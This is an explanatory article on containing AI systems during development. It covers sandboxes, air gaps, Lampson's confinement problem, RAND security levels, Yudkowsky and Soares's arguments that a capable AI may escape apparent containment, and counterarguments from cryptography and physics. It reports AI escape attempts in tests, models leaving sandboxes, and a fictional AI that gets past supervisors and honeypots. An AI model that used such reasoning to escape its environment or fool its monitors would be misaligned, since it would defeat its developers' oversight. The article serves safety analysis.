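# Why an AI's intelligence relative to humans matters for containing it during development

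## What it means to contain an AI while it is being developed

In AI safety, containment means keeping an AI system from affecting anything outside the environment its developers have set for it. Older writing also calls this boxing or confinement. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an encyclopedia entry by Bloom and Multicore on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, divides the problem into whether developers can keep a powerful AI from interacting with the world and whether they can keep it from persuading someone to let it out.

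For a long time, containing an AI during development was mostly a subject of speculation. It became a practical problem once companies began to run models that write and execute code, inside environments meant to hold them, before anyone outside the company had access. In 2026 some models left those environments. People design and check the barriers, and they can close only the gaps they think of. Whether an AI could find a gap they missed depends partly on how capable it is compared with them. Researchers disagree about how much that comparison matters, and whether it matters at all for some kinds of barrier.

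### The stages before release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a general-purpose AI model in stages. They first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes that data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, while an automatic procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any task. Developers then refine it in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, in which they reward good outputs and penalize bad ones. Finally, they combine the model with other software, such as filters, web access and tools, and deploy the system.

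A model learns its abilities from data, so its developers cannot tell from its design what it can do and have to run it to find out. They run it constantly, alternating between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. Post-training also involves running the model, because it has to produce an answer before anyone can reward the answer. If developers want a model that writes good software, they usually have to execute its programs to check them. If they want an agent, meaning a model set to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or browser, they have to supply the tools, because testing a model without a command line gives them little evidence of what it would do with one.

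Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) pointed out a problem with testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as people at most mental tasks, in *The AGI Containment Problem*. Testing is the main way to learn how intelligent such a system is and what it is trying to do. But if the system can find new security flaws, the test itself is risky, and the developers discover this only by running it.

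Companies often use a model internally for a long time between testing and release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Kwon and Casper report that companies are often less strict with a model during this period than after its release. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems read private code, modify experimental code and start training runs, none of which they offer to customers.

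*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, criticized safety policies that center on a check just before release. It argued that such a check does nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or internal use, and that developers should at least test for dangerous abilities before staff use the model widely.

### Kinds of barrier

The most common barrier is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts a program's access to other systems. Some sandboxes rely on the operating system. The developer lists the files and other resources the program may use, and the operating system blocks access to everything else. A virtual machine goes further and runs a second operating system inside the first, with limited control over the hardware. Both are software, so both can have security flaws. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy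 (2017) searched a public database of such flaws for *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* and found that every major sandboxing and virtualization product they looked at had had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years.

The sandbox usually sits inside a restricted network, where the model's machine can reach only a few approved servers, such as one that holds software needed for a task. An air gap is stricter because it physically separates a computer or network from all outside networks. It is also very inconvenient, and people under pressure tend to weaken it. Babcock and his coauthors noted in 2016 that developers may create unintended connections while working around a technical problem. An air gap also doesn't stop a system from tampering with the records of its own test.

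An AI behind an air gap can still affect the outside world through the people who read its results. An output channel is any route by which what happens inside the contained environment can affect people or machines outside it, such as a chat window, a log file, or a program that an engineer copies out and runs elsewhere. Developers can therefore also restrict what their staff pass in and out. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied an extreme case, an "Oracle AI" that does nothing in the world except answer questions, and found considerable difficulties even there. Developers could restrict the AI further to a handful of multiple-choice answers, but it would then be of very little use, even though it would have very little room for persuasion.

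Every barrier on this list similarly makes the system less useful. A system whose results reach nobody is safe to run but has no use, so developers always leave some channel open and have to decide how narrow to make it.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The technical question is much older than modern AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973), a computer scientist at Xerox, imagined a customer running somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. Operating systems could already stop the service from opening files it had no right to see. Lampson asked the harder question of how to stop it from passing on data the customer had deliberately given it.

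Lampson began by listing possible leaks. An obvious one was for the service to save the data in a file that its owner could collect later. Others were less obvious. The owner has to receive a bill, and the service could encode a little information in the amount. The service could also vary how heavily it loaded the shared computer, in a pattern that another program could detect by watching the machine's performance. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one that was not intended to carry information at all.

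The simplest remedy Lampson considered was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. This would work, but he rejected it as "quite impractical" because a program needs the operating system for almost everything, and even innocent-looking requests to it can carry a signal. He then allowed a confined program to call another program if the customer trusts that program or if it is also confined. The customer must therefore trust the operating system, which cannot be confined, and its designers must list and block every channel through it. For bills and covert channels, Lampson proposed that the customer decide in advance what goes into them, for example by fixing the price, and that the operating system enforce the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down. Where this was too inefficient, the customer could accept a limit on how fast information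 leaked.

Lampson thought confinement was feasible, but in arguing this he assumed that his list of channels was complete. He conceded that his examples covered the possibilities he had been able to think of, and that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

Containing an AI differs from Lampson's confinement problem in two ways. Lampson's service had an owner outside waiting to receive the data, whereas an AI may have no accomplice. Also, the service could only leak data, while an AI that reaches another machine can act there. In both problems, defenders can block the channels they have listed but have no sure way of knowing whether the list is complete.

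### Secure against whom

In practice, developers follow ordinary security standards rather than aiming for a complete list. These standards call for protections that are designed and tested against known threats and human attackers, and balanced against cost and usefulness. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), sets out the best-known scheme of this kind for AI companies. It covers theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. After interviewing more than 30 experts, RAND identified 38 ways a thief might get the weights and set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker it should stop.

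| Level | What it should stop | Examples of the attacker | Independent layers of security required |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers | None specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies | 4 |
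| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions | The most capable states | 8 |

RAND scored how feasible each route was for each of five classes of attacker, and generally assigned a defense to the lowest security level whose attackers could manage the route it blocks. Eight of the 38 routes were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but within reach of one or both of the stronger ones. A company could leave those eight undefended, meet SL3, and truthfully call itself secure, because "secure" means secure against a particular class of attacker.

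RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written in collaboration with AI laboratories and government partners, turns RAND's top level into specific requirements that organizations can add to a widely used US government catalog of security controls. Its requirements are designed for defense against an institution with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework from weights to the know-how behind AI systems, again matching five levels to five classes of adversary.

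RAND's 2024 security levels rate defenses against people who try to steal a model, not against the model itself as it runs on the company's machines. SL3 comes closest. At that level, RAND advises defenders to assume that an attacker may be an insider, may know of flaws that nobody else has discovered, or may have studied the system for longer than its developers did. A model in a sandbox fits at least the first description, since it starts inside the company's systems. To judge which level would contain it, a developer would need to know which class of attacker it most resembles.

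### Relative intelligence

Relative intelligence here means how good an AI is at the tasks that matter for escaping its environment, compared with the people who build and guard that environment.

For containment, the tasks that matter are those that could help a model escape, and skill at them can differ from general ability. The same is true of people, since few good lawyers could break into a computer network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because the same system can excel at difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. The skills relevant to escape include finding flaws in software, persuading people, noticing the signs of a test, and carrying out a long plan. A model could be mediocre at most office work and still be much better than its guards at finding software flaws, or it could be superb at chemistry and pose no threat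 to a well-made sandbox. A high score on a general exam is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could escape.

An AI's intelligence relative to humans also changes during development. According to the same report, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models larger. At both stages, the model is already running inside its container. Developers may build a sandbox for one model and still be using it months later for a much more capable one. Babcock and his coauthors concluded in 2016 that a container must stay secure even if the AI inside turns out to be significantly more intelligent than its developers expected.

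### What an AI can do and what it wants

Containment is one of two broad ways to keep a powerful AI from doing harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the two in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on what Bostrom calls the control problem. Danaher explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) that engineers face this problem during development, when they create the precursor to a superintelligence.

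Capability control means limiting what the AI can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists several forms of it, including boxing, stunting (limiting the AI's abilities or information) and tripwires (hidden tests that lead to a shutdown if the AI crosses some line). Motivation selection means choosing what the AI wants. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same series, gives the examples of writing human values directly into the system, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and "domesticity", which means giving the AI goals that limit how much it wants to interfere with.

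Capability control is appealing because it does not require anyone to know the AI's motives. *Option control*, a later essay that restates Bostrom's distinction, points out that an AI's motives don't affect whether it takes over if it has no way to do so. If the controls have a gap, motives matter a great deal because they determine whether the AI uses it. Any goal that the AI would serve better by leaving its environment is a motive to escape, even without hostility or a wish for freedom. Finishing an assigned task can be such a goal.

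There are four main views on how far containment can be relied on. One is that it fails against a system much more capable than its guards, because the system will find a way out that they did not foresee. Another is that some barriers hold against any intelligence, because no system can use a physical connection that does not exist. A third, based on theoretical arguments, is that guaranteed containment is impossible in principle. The fourth, which Babcock and colleagues took in their 2017 guidelines, is that containment is only a temporary measure that gives developers time to study an AI and instill motives that would make the barriers unnecessary.

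## The argument that an AI may look contained and still be able to escape

The claim that a container fails against a system much more capable than its guards predates any system it could apply to. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected people to create superhuman intelligence within about thirty years. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who agreed that such machines were coming and posed a threat. Drexler thought people could surround them with rules or physical barriers and then safely examine and use their results.

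Vinge replied with a thought experiment. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own houses, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that within some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The ratio matters a lot because ten years of thinking for the prisoner is about five minutes for the masters.

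The prisoner in this story thinks faster than an ordinary person but is no wiser. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity". He thought that a better kind of mind would be a much bigger step, since a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. The prisoner escapes through its advice, without breaking a lock, and that advice is the reason for keeping a prisoner.

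This argument is thin. Vinge doesn't explain how the escape would work, and it depends on the masters acting on the advice. Readers also supply the motive themselves, because anyone who imagines being a prisoner imagines wanting to leave. But the story contains an idea that later writers developed, that guards cannot anticipate everything a more capable prisoner might think of.

### The argument as four premises

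Eliezer Yudkowsky did the most to develop it. He is a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and he wrote about containment in entries for Arbital, an online reference on the subject. He returned to it with Nate Soares in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and on the book's website. None of these texts sets out the whole argument in order. Assembled from them, it goes like this:

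1. Developers can close only the ways out that they think of.
2. A system more able than its developers can think of ways out that they did not.
3. The system's ability grows during development, while the barriers stay the same.
4. Nothing visible marks the point at which the system becomes able to leave.

A system may therefore already be able to escape when its developers have closed every way out they know of and have seen no escape, a state called apparent containment. Whether it will escape is a separate question. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that containment is impossible in principle, which other writers defend with a proof about undecidable problems.

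Yudkowsky argues at length that a more capable system can think of escape routes its developers missed. Hardly anyone argues for the other premise, that developers block only the routes they think of. Yudkowsky mostly takes it for granted, and Lampson came closest to arguing for it when he conceded that his list of leaks might be incomplete. The premise is open to question, because a sandbox that refuses every action outside a short permitted list also blocks routes nobody thought of. But developers cannot repair a flaw in the sandbox itself until somebody notices it.

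Yudkowsky also claims that the system's ability grows, but he only implies that the barriers stay the same. Vinge claims that nothing visible marks the point of danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares make the same claim in more detail.

The argument is partly a criticism of ordinary security standards. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about computer security, one character says that someone protecting a very simple system on the internet may be able to look up the usual defenses and rely on software that others have already checked. If the system is very novel, they have to invent the best practices themselves. A sandbox for an AI model uses a lot of well-tested software, but the model inside it is a new kind of system.

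### Deep Blue and the limits of prediction

Yudkowsky's case begins with the rule that an author cannot work out what a much smarter character would do. In Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he quotes Vinge's account of writing a story about a character with greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story.

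Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the general claim that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they gave up the ability to predict its exact moves when they built a program that played better than they did.

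They could still predict that Deep Blue would usually win. Yudkowsky calls this combination of less confidence about the moves and more confidence about the result "Vingean uncertainty." He illustrates it with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that chooses its moves at random, with the same probabilities that an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer makes the same prediction about each player's next move but expects very different results. When Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, the move is probably stronger than the observer realized, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

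A program that issues commands at random might run in a sandbox for years without hitting a flaw by accident. That would be poor evidence that the sandbox could contain a program that chooses its commands in order to escape.

A reader of Arbital's entry objected that people with enough time could predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its calculations on paper. This is correct, but it amounts to running the system, and the container is there because running the system is risky.

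Vinge's principle alone does not show that an AI could escape. A weak player cannot predict which move Deep Blue will choose, but can list all its legal moves, perhaps twenty in a given position, and be certain that it will choose one of them. If a sandbox worked like a chessboard, developers could list every action open to the AI and block the ones that lead out, without having to guess which one it would prefer. The argument therefore also has to show that developers cannot list every action.

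### Tic-tac-toe in the real world

Yudkowsky (2015) named this condition in *Cognitive uncontainability*. An AI is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do there. The condition depends on the domain as well as the AI. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, because the novice cannot imagine everything it might play, but it is easy to contain in the wider world, where the novice knows it will not reach out and upset the board.

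People can work through the entire game of tic-tac-toe, so a human who knows the basic strategy can at least draw against any player, however intelligent. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only while the player has no options outside the game. Every computer is part of the real world, however simple the task it is running. Suppose a computer player could turn its own circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Those options would have been available all along, and the humans' analysis of the game would have missed them.

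A companion entry, *rich domain*, defines the property that makes the difference. A domain is "rich", relative to human intelligence, to the extent that it has too many irregular possibilities for people to search out all the best strategies, and its known rules don't let people easily rule events out. The entry ranks tic-tac-toe, chess and go, treated as pure logic, as the poorest of its examples. It places real-world tic-tac-toe just above go, followed by the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole.

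The dispute is largely about where a sandbox belongs on that scale. Its design is close to chess, since the designers write down what the program may do, but it runs on an operating system and hardware that nobody fully understands. The record of critical flaws that Babcock and his coauthors collected is a good reason to place real sandboxes well above chess.

The entry *real is rich* asserts that almost all real-world problems occupy rich domains, or might for all that people know. As a rough estimate based on this claim, it says people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms every human at every mental task, is uncontainable. The exception is a system whose options are no more complicated than those of a machine that can only prove theorems.

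Arbital also leaves open how confident anyone could reasonably be that a sandbox has truly contained an AI, even if conditions are as good as possible and the AI has no rich output channel. The highest reasonable probability could be nearer 20% or nearer 80%. Neither number comes from measurement, and a range this wide suggests that the general argument can settle little about a particular sandbox.

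An AI does not have to be more intelligent than its developers to escape. Yudkowsky points out that a system could be less competent than people overall and still surprise them, if it searches a part of the possibilities that they handle badly. He thinks this describes most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things. Suppose developers have found and closed a hundred ways out, and the AI can find only three. If one of the three is not among the hundred, the AI can leave. Greater relative intelligence makes this more likely because a more capable system will usually find more ways out, but the likelihood also depends on how much the AI's search overlaps with the developers'.

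### The air conditioner

In all these cases, developers would recognize the way out if somebody showed it to them. Yudkowsky also describes a strong form of cognitive uncontainability, in which they would not. He imagines people in the eleventh century trying to cool a house. They might think of bringing in cool water from a nearby river. If someone showed them a sketch of an air conditioner without explaining it or running the machine, they would not see it as a good solution, because it depends on facts about pressure, heat and electricity that they did not know.

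An AI is strongly uncontainable when it knows facts that people lack and can use them to build strategies that people would not expect to work, even after seeing the plan. Yudkowsky adds in Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* that people may then be unable to put a low ceiling on how well the AI could do. Strong uncontainability also weakens the obvious safeguard of having people review the AI's plans before it acts. Reviewers can reject a plan they recognize as dangerous, but an eleventh-century reviewer would have had no reason to reject the air conditioner.

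The strong form is much more speculative than the ordinary one, and the argument about apparent containment does not depend on it. Engineers regularly discover software flaws that have existed for years, and other engineers understand these flaws once someone explains them. An AI only somewhat better than its guards at finding such flaws could escape an imperfect sandbox without any new science.

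### Yudkowsky and Soares on boxing

On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case similar to Vinge's advice-giving prisoner. They answer the question *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* by arguing that developers won't do it and that it wouldn't work if they did.

The first part of the argument is that companies choose not to isolate their AIs. They now work hard to connect them to the internet, because an AI that can read email and browse the web makes more money. Fifteen years earlier, skeptics had assumed that anyone who built a powerful AI would let it communicate only with highly trained and suspicious gatekeepers, an idea Yudkowsky and Soares call "quaint". Even a model with no internet access during training usually trains on computers that have it. Companies also let models run arbitrary code, and the limits they set on that code regularly fail.

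That does not show that a careful company would fail, so the book tells a story about one. Galvanic, the developer, uses AI supervisors and honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, but its AI, Sable, gets past them. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that if Galvanic had been careless, readers might have thought the AI succeeded only because the writers were cynical about AI companies. This is a fair reason to write the story that way, but a story can only show that such an escape is conceivable, not how likely it is.

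The second part of the argument is that an AI buried in a dozen meters of concrete would be safe but useless, so developers have to let somebody act on its output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this person Alice. If the AI is to produce technology that no human could invent, Alice will almost certainly have to do many things that she does not fully understand, and the AI will in effect be acting through her. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if this gives the AI enough influence to do great good, it also gives it enough to do harm. Their argument is more general than a claim about manipulation, which is how people often read it, though Yudkowsky does say that he once persuaded someone to let him out while playing the part of an AI.

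Unlike the four-premise argument, this one holds even if the barrier has no flaw. It is strongest for a finished superintelligence that people use for inventions. Developers who are still training and testing a system often need much less output from it. For example, they can run its programs inside the sandbox and let out only a score. A score is still an output channel, but a far narrower one than the design for a new machine. During development, the risk that someone overlooked a way out seems more pressing.

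### Growth without a signal

Comparing an AI with its developers at one point in time misses later changes in the AI. In Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, Yudkowsky lists gains in ability that are rapid relative to how fast people can react among the properties that make an AI hard to handle. He expects such gains if a system improves a lot with extra hardware, or if its programmers are quickly making its algorithms more efficient, and several problems could then arise at once.

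Yudkowsky applies this to testing in Arbital's *Context disaster*. The entry answers an objection, summarized by Danaher, that developers can make sure an AI is friendly by testing it rigorously in a constrained environment before they release it. Yudkowsky compares such testing to drawing samples from a barrel. Random draws from one barrel can support statistical guarantees about later draws from the same barrel but not about draws from a different one, though they may still be informative if the barrels are similar. But an AI that has become much more capable since its last test may differ in the respects that matter.

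Two of the failures he lists directly concern containment. The isolation may fail, for instance because the people watching the AI connect it to the outside world. Or the AI may be more capable than developers think, because they misjudged it or because it improved unexpectedly quickly. In either case, developers end up with an AI that never really passed the test.

An AI's behavior can also change as it becomes more capable, even if its goal stays the same. Yudkowsky describes an AI with the goal of making people smile. While it is weak, it can only do this by performing its tasks well. Once it is more capable, it has other options, such as giving people heroin. In his notation, the AI first chooses the best policy from a narrow set, Π₁, and later from a wider set, Π₂, where the best policy can be terrible even if the earlier one was fine. Similarly, an AI that has never tried to escape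 may never have had a workable plan that involved escaping.

Vinge thought the arrival of superhuman intelligence would probably surprise even the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that their previous models had all been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. In *Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect such a surprise. Danger may not grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so AIs still too weak to be dangerous may never do anything unmistakably alarming.

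Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people get used to the signs they do see. By 2025 AIs had already tried to escape in laboratory tests, though rarely and in contrived settings, and they describe the response as a collective shrug. They expect slightly more competent attempts to attract no more attention, until one works. They therefore concede that failed attempts are visible, and these attempts are evidence of both a motive and some ability. This is compatible with their argument, because developers still can't tell from a series of failures when the first success will come. But "nothing visible" is too strong if it means that developers would have no warning at all.

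Developers could look for the point at which an AI becomes dangerous by giving it a fake way out and seeing whether it tries to escape. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled, and that an AI told about an escape route is in a noticeably different situation from one that has built a route itself and understands it in detail. Their objection mainly concerns whether an AI would betray its makers. It has less force against tests of ability, because a developer who wants to know whether a model can find flaws in software can openly ask it to find some.

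### Fifty undiscovered flaws

A barrier can become less safe without changing. Suppose a finished sandbox still has fifty flaws that its developers don't know about, any one of which would let an AI escape. While inside, the AI finds each flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it misses all fifty is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, so the probability that it finds at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰.

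| Probability of finding any given flaw | Probability of finding at least one of fifty | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | about 39% | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | about 92% | 2.5 |

The sandbox is the same in every row. If an AI moves from the top row to the bottom row during development, its chance of finding a way out rises from 1 in 20 to more than 9 in 10. At the end, it would still miss any particular flaw 95% of the time.

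The example also shows why apparent containment is weak evidence of real containment. At *p* = 0.001, there is about a 95% chance that the AI finds nothing and the developers see no escape. With a perfect sandbox, that chance is 100%. Because the two probabilities are so close, seeing no escape hardly helps the developers tell which sandbox they have.

Assuming independence may overstate the danger. Flaws in the same software often resemble each other, so an AI that finds one may be more likely to find the others. In the extreme case, where it finds either all fifty or none, its chance of finding at least one is *p*. At *p* = 0.05, that is 5% instead of 92%. Real flaws probably fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme.

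The fixed count assumes that developers never repair a flaw or introduce a new one. If they repaired forty of the fifty flaws before the AI reached *p* = 0.05, its chance of finding at least one of the rest would be about 40%, down from 92%. They would have to repair forty-nine to lower it to 5%.

These chances also depend on one flaw being enough. Suppose instead that the AI has to get through two layers, with twenty-five flaws in each. Its chance of finding a flaw in both is about 0.06% at *p* = 0.001 and about 52% at *p* = 0.05. The second layer makes the weaker AI about eighty times less likely to succeed, but reduces the stronger AI's chance by less than half.

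### What the argument needs

The AI can escape only if the barrier has a flaw. If the sandbox in the example has none, the formula gives zero for every value of *p*, so the AI's intelligence makes no difference. Someone who thinks a particular barrier has no flaws can accept everything Yudkowsky writes about Deep Blue and still trust that barrier.

The environment must also be rich enough for intelligence to help, which Yudkowsky calls "the key premise" of cognitive uncontainability. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich enough because people can explore all of it. His second kind of case is a problem where a good solution exists but nothing nearby hints at where it is. Guessing a long random password is like this, because a cleverer guesser has no real advantage if every wrong guess looks equally wrong. A barrier that left an AI with only problems of this kind could hold against a system far more capable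 than its designers.

The argument also assumes that the AI has a motive to escape. This assumption is easier to satisfy than the story of Vinge's prisoner suggests, because finishing an assigned task can be a motive. But an AI with no such motive could stay contained throughout its development even if it were able to escape.

Finally, the argument requires that repairs fail to keep pace with the AI's growing ability. The classic texts offer little evidence on this. In a passage about OpenAI, Pueyo's *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* quotes an unnamed staffer who says that people there always try to patch the gaps after a model breaks out of a sandbox, but cannot patch everything "a creative AI can do". One anonymous remark in a newsletter is weak support for such an important assumption. Developers can also use a capable model to search their own sandbox for flaws, so the same growth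 in ability that raises *p* could reduce the number of flaws left to find. This works only if the model reports the flaws it finds and the developers fix them before putting a more capable model in the same sandbox.

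## The view that some barriers hold however intelligent the AI is

Some researchers think developers can build nearly flawless barriers by making escape depend on something that no amount of intelligence can do.

RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater make the fullest case for this view in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025). They argue that even a superintelligence, which some believe would be all but omnipotent, would have to operate within the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can design around those limits. They present this as a hypothesis that needs testing and accept that perfect containment may never exist. They hope to make an attack take so much time and so many resources that people can notice it and respond. Their report is mainly about protecting American infrastructure from an AI that is already at large,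 but the same limits apply to an AI in a sandbox.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow four ideas from security engineering. Primitives are basic building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics. Protocols define how the primitives work together, practices add the constraints that keep the protocols usable in real life, and a threat model specifies what an attacker can do. A limit of nature can guarantee only the primitives, so the protocols and practices can still go wrong.

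In an illustration of the approach, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message that an AI adversary, AIvan, wants to read. At first AIvan can only find keys stored on a computer, but by the end it can invent new physics. As its abilities grow, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, switch to encryption that resists quantum computers, and finally use a code that nobody can break by calculation.

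### Limits of computation

Encryption relies on problems that take too many steps for any computer to finish. A typical secret key is a random string of 256 bits, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. A machine that tried a trillion trillion keys per second would need about 2 × 10⁴⁵ years to try half of them. A quantum computer working at the same rate could use a shortcut but would still need about ten million years.

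*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, lists a related physical limit called Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. If the ordinary machine erased a single bit for each key at room temperature, trying every key would take more energy than the Sun gives off in 10²² years.

On this view, encryption and digital signatures could help contain an AI however intelligent it is. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Developers could require one on every message that leaves the AI's sandbox and keep the key outside the sandbox. Greater intelligence would not help the AI guess a random key.

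*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, argues for building all barriers against AI from hard problems. Intelligence has no agreed technical definition, but computer scientists can define precisely how hard a problem is. Their results cover every possible method of solving it, whoever or whatever discovers the method. The essay concludes that hard problems can be used to build "boxes that no intelligence can escape."

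This claim is too strong, because nobody has proved that the problems behind ordinary encryption are hard. The essay concedes that mathematicians have not settled whether P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Almost all of them believe that P does not equal NP, but if it did, most practical encryption would fail.

Even a proof that P and NP differ might not limit an AI that needs only a good answer to a typical case. As *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, such results mostly concern methods that must solve every case of a problem, including the worst. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The general problem is extremely hard, yet people have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is within 0.05% of the shortest. This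 argument is weaker for encryption, because cryptographers choose random cases that they believe are almost all hard, and a nearly correct key is useless.

AI may also give researchers reason to doubt these beliefs. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that solving certain logic puzzles takes time that grows exponentially with their size. Refuting it would not by itself break any code, since a method can be faster than exponential and still too slow to be practical. But many researchers had treated the conjecture as a safe assumption.

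### A hard problem compared with an undiscovered flaw

Trusting a sandbox that nobody has broken also means assuming, without proof, that it has no usable flaw. There are still good reasons to trust a well-studied hard problem more.

One difference between the P versus NP question and a company's sandbox is how thoroughly people have studied them. Mathematicians around the world have worked on P versus NP for more than fifty years, and the question has not changed in that time. A sandbox may be a few months old, with perhaps a dozen engineers having examined it, and each update can introduce flaws that earlier checks could not have found.

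Defenders can also make a hard problem harder as attackers improve. Adding one bit to a random key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, and takes the defender almost no extra computation. If an AI becomes a thousand times faster at trying keys, ten more bits cancel the gain. Developers can't strengthen an ordinary sandbox this predictably, because they can look for more flaws but don't know how many are left.

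The disadvantage is that a barrier based on a hard problem can fail everywhere at once. A fast method for solving the problem behind a popular encryption scheme would affect everyone who relies on that scheme, whereas a flaw in one sandbox product affects only its users.

A hard problem can also protect only part of a system. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites the documents that Edward Snowden leaked about the US National Security Agency. According to them, the agency got around encryption in many ways, including legal orders and tampering with equipment, and seldom needed a mathematical breakthrough. Similarly, an AI in a sandbox would have no reason to attack a cryptographic signature if the program that checks signatures had a bug. A sandbox also has to run whatever code the model writes, which is much more complicated than guarding a key.

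### Limits of information

A guarantee based on information theory is stronger than one based on computational difficulty. The last code that Alice and Bob use is a one-time pad. The message *m* is a string of bits, and they share a random key *k* of the same length. Alice sends *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, flipping each bit of the message where the key has a 1. AIvan intercepts *c*. For every message *m*′ Alice might have sent, exactly one key, *c* ⊕ *m*′, would have produced the same *c*. All keys are equally likely, so *c* gives AIvan no evidence about which message she sent. This is a theorem, and it holds even if AIvan has unlimited computing power.

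In exchange, Alice and Bob need a truly random key as long as everything they will ever send, and they can use each part only once. They also have to deliver the key safely and keep it secret. Developers could use such a code to hide a few things from an AI, such as the passwords for an outer network, but it would not stop the AI from acting on what it already knows.

Information theory also supports limiting bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass through a channel. A channel with a capacity of 1,000 bits per second cannot carry more, whoever uses it. A model with a trillion eight-bit weights would need about 250 years to copy itself out through such a channel. The limit therefore protects very well against the model escaping or a thief stealing its weights. But the same channel can carry a short message in a second, which may be all the AI needs.

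### Limits of physics

An air gap relies on signals needing something to travel through. Even a clever program cannot send data out without a cable or some other path. Yudkowsky's imaginary computer got around this by turning its circuits into a radio. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, defends against this. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that such shielding existed but that few people outside the military used it.

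Genewein and colleagues add limits of time and knowledge. Building things takes time and energy, and some experiments cannot run faster than the physical processes they study. An AI also cannot discover a fact by reasoning alone if none of its observations bear on it. Developers can use the limit on knowledge by giving the AI little information about its surroundings, though a model trained on much of the internet will already have learned a lot about common security software.

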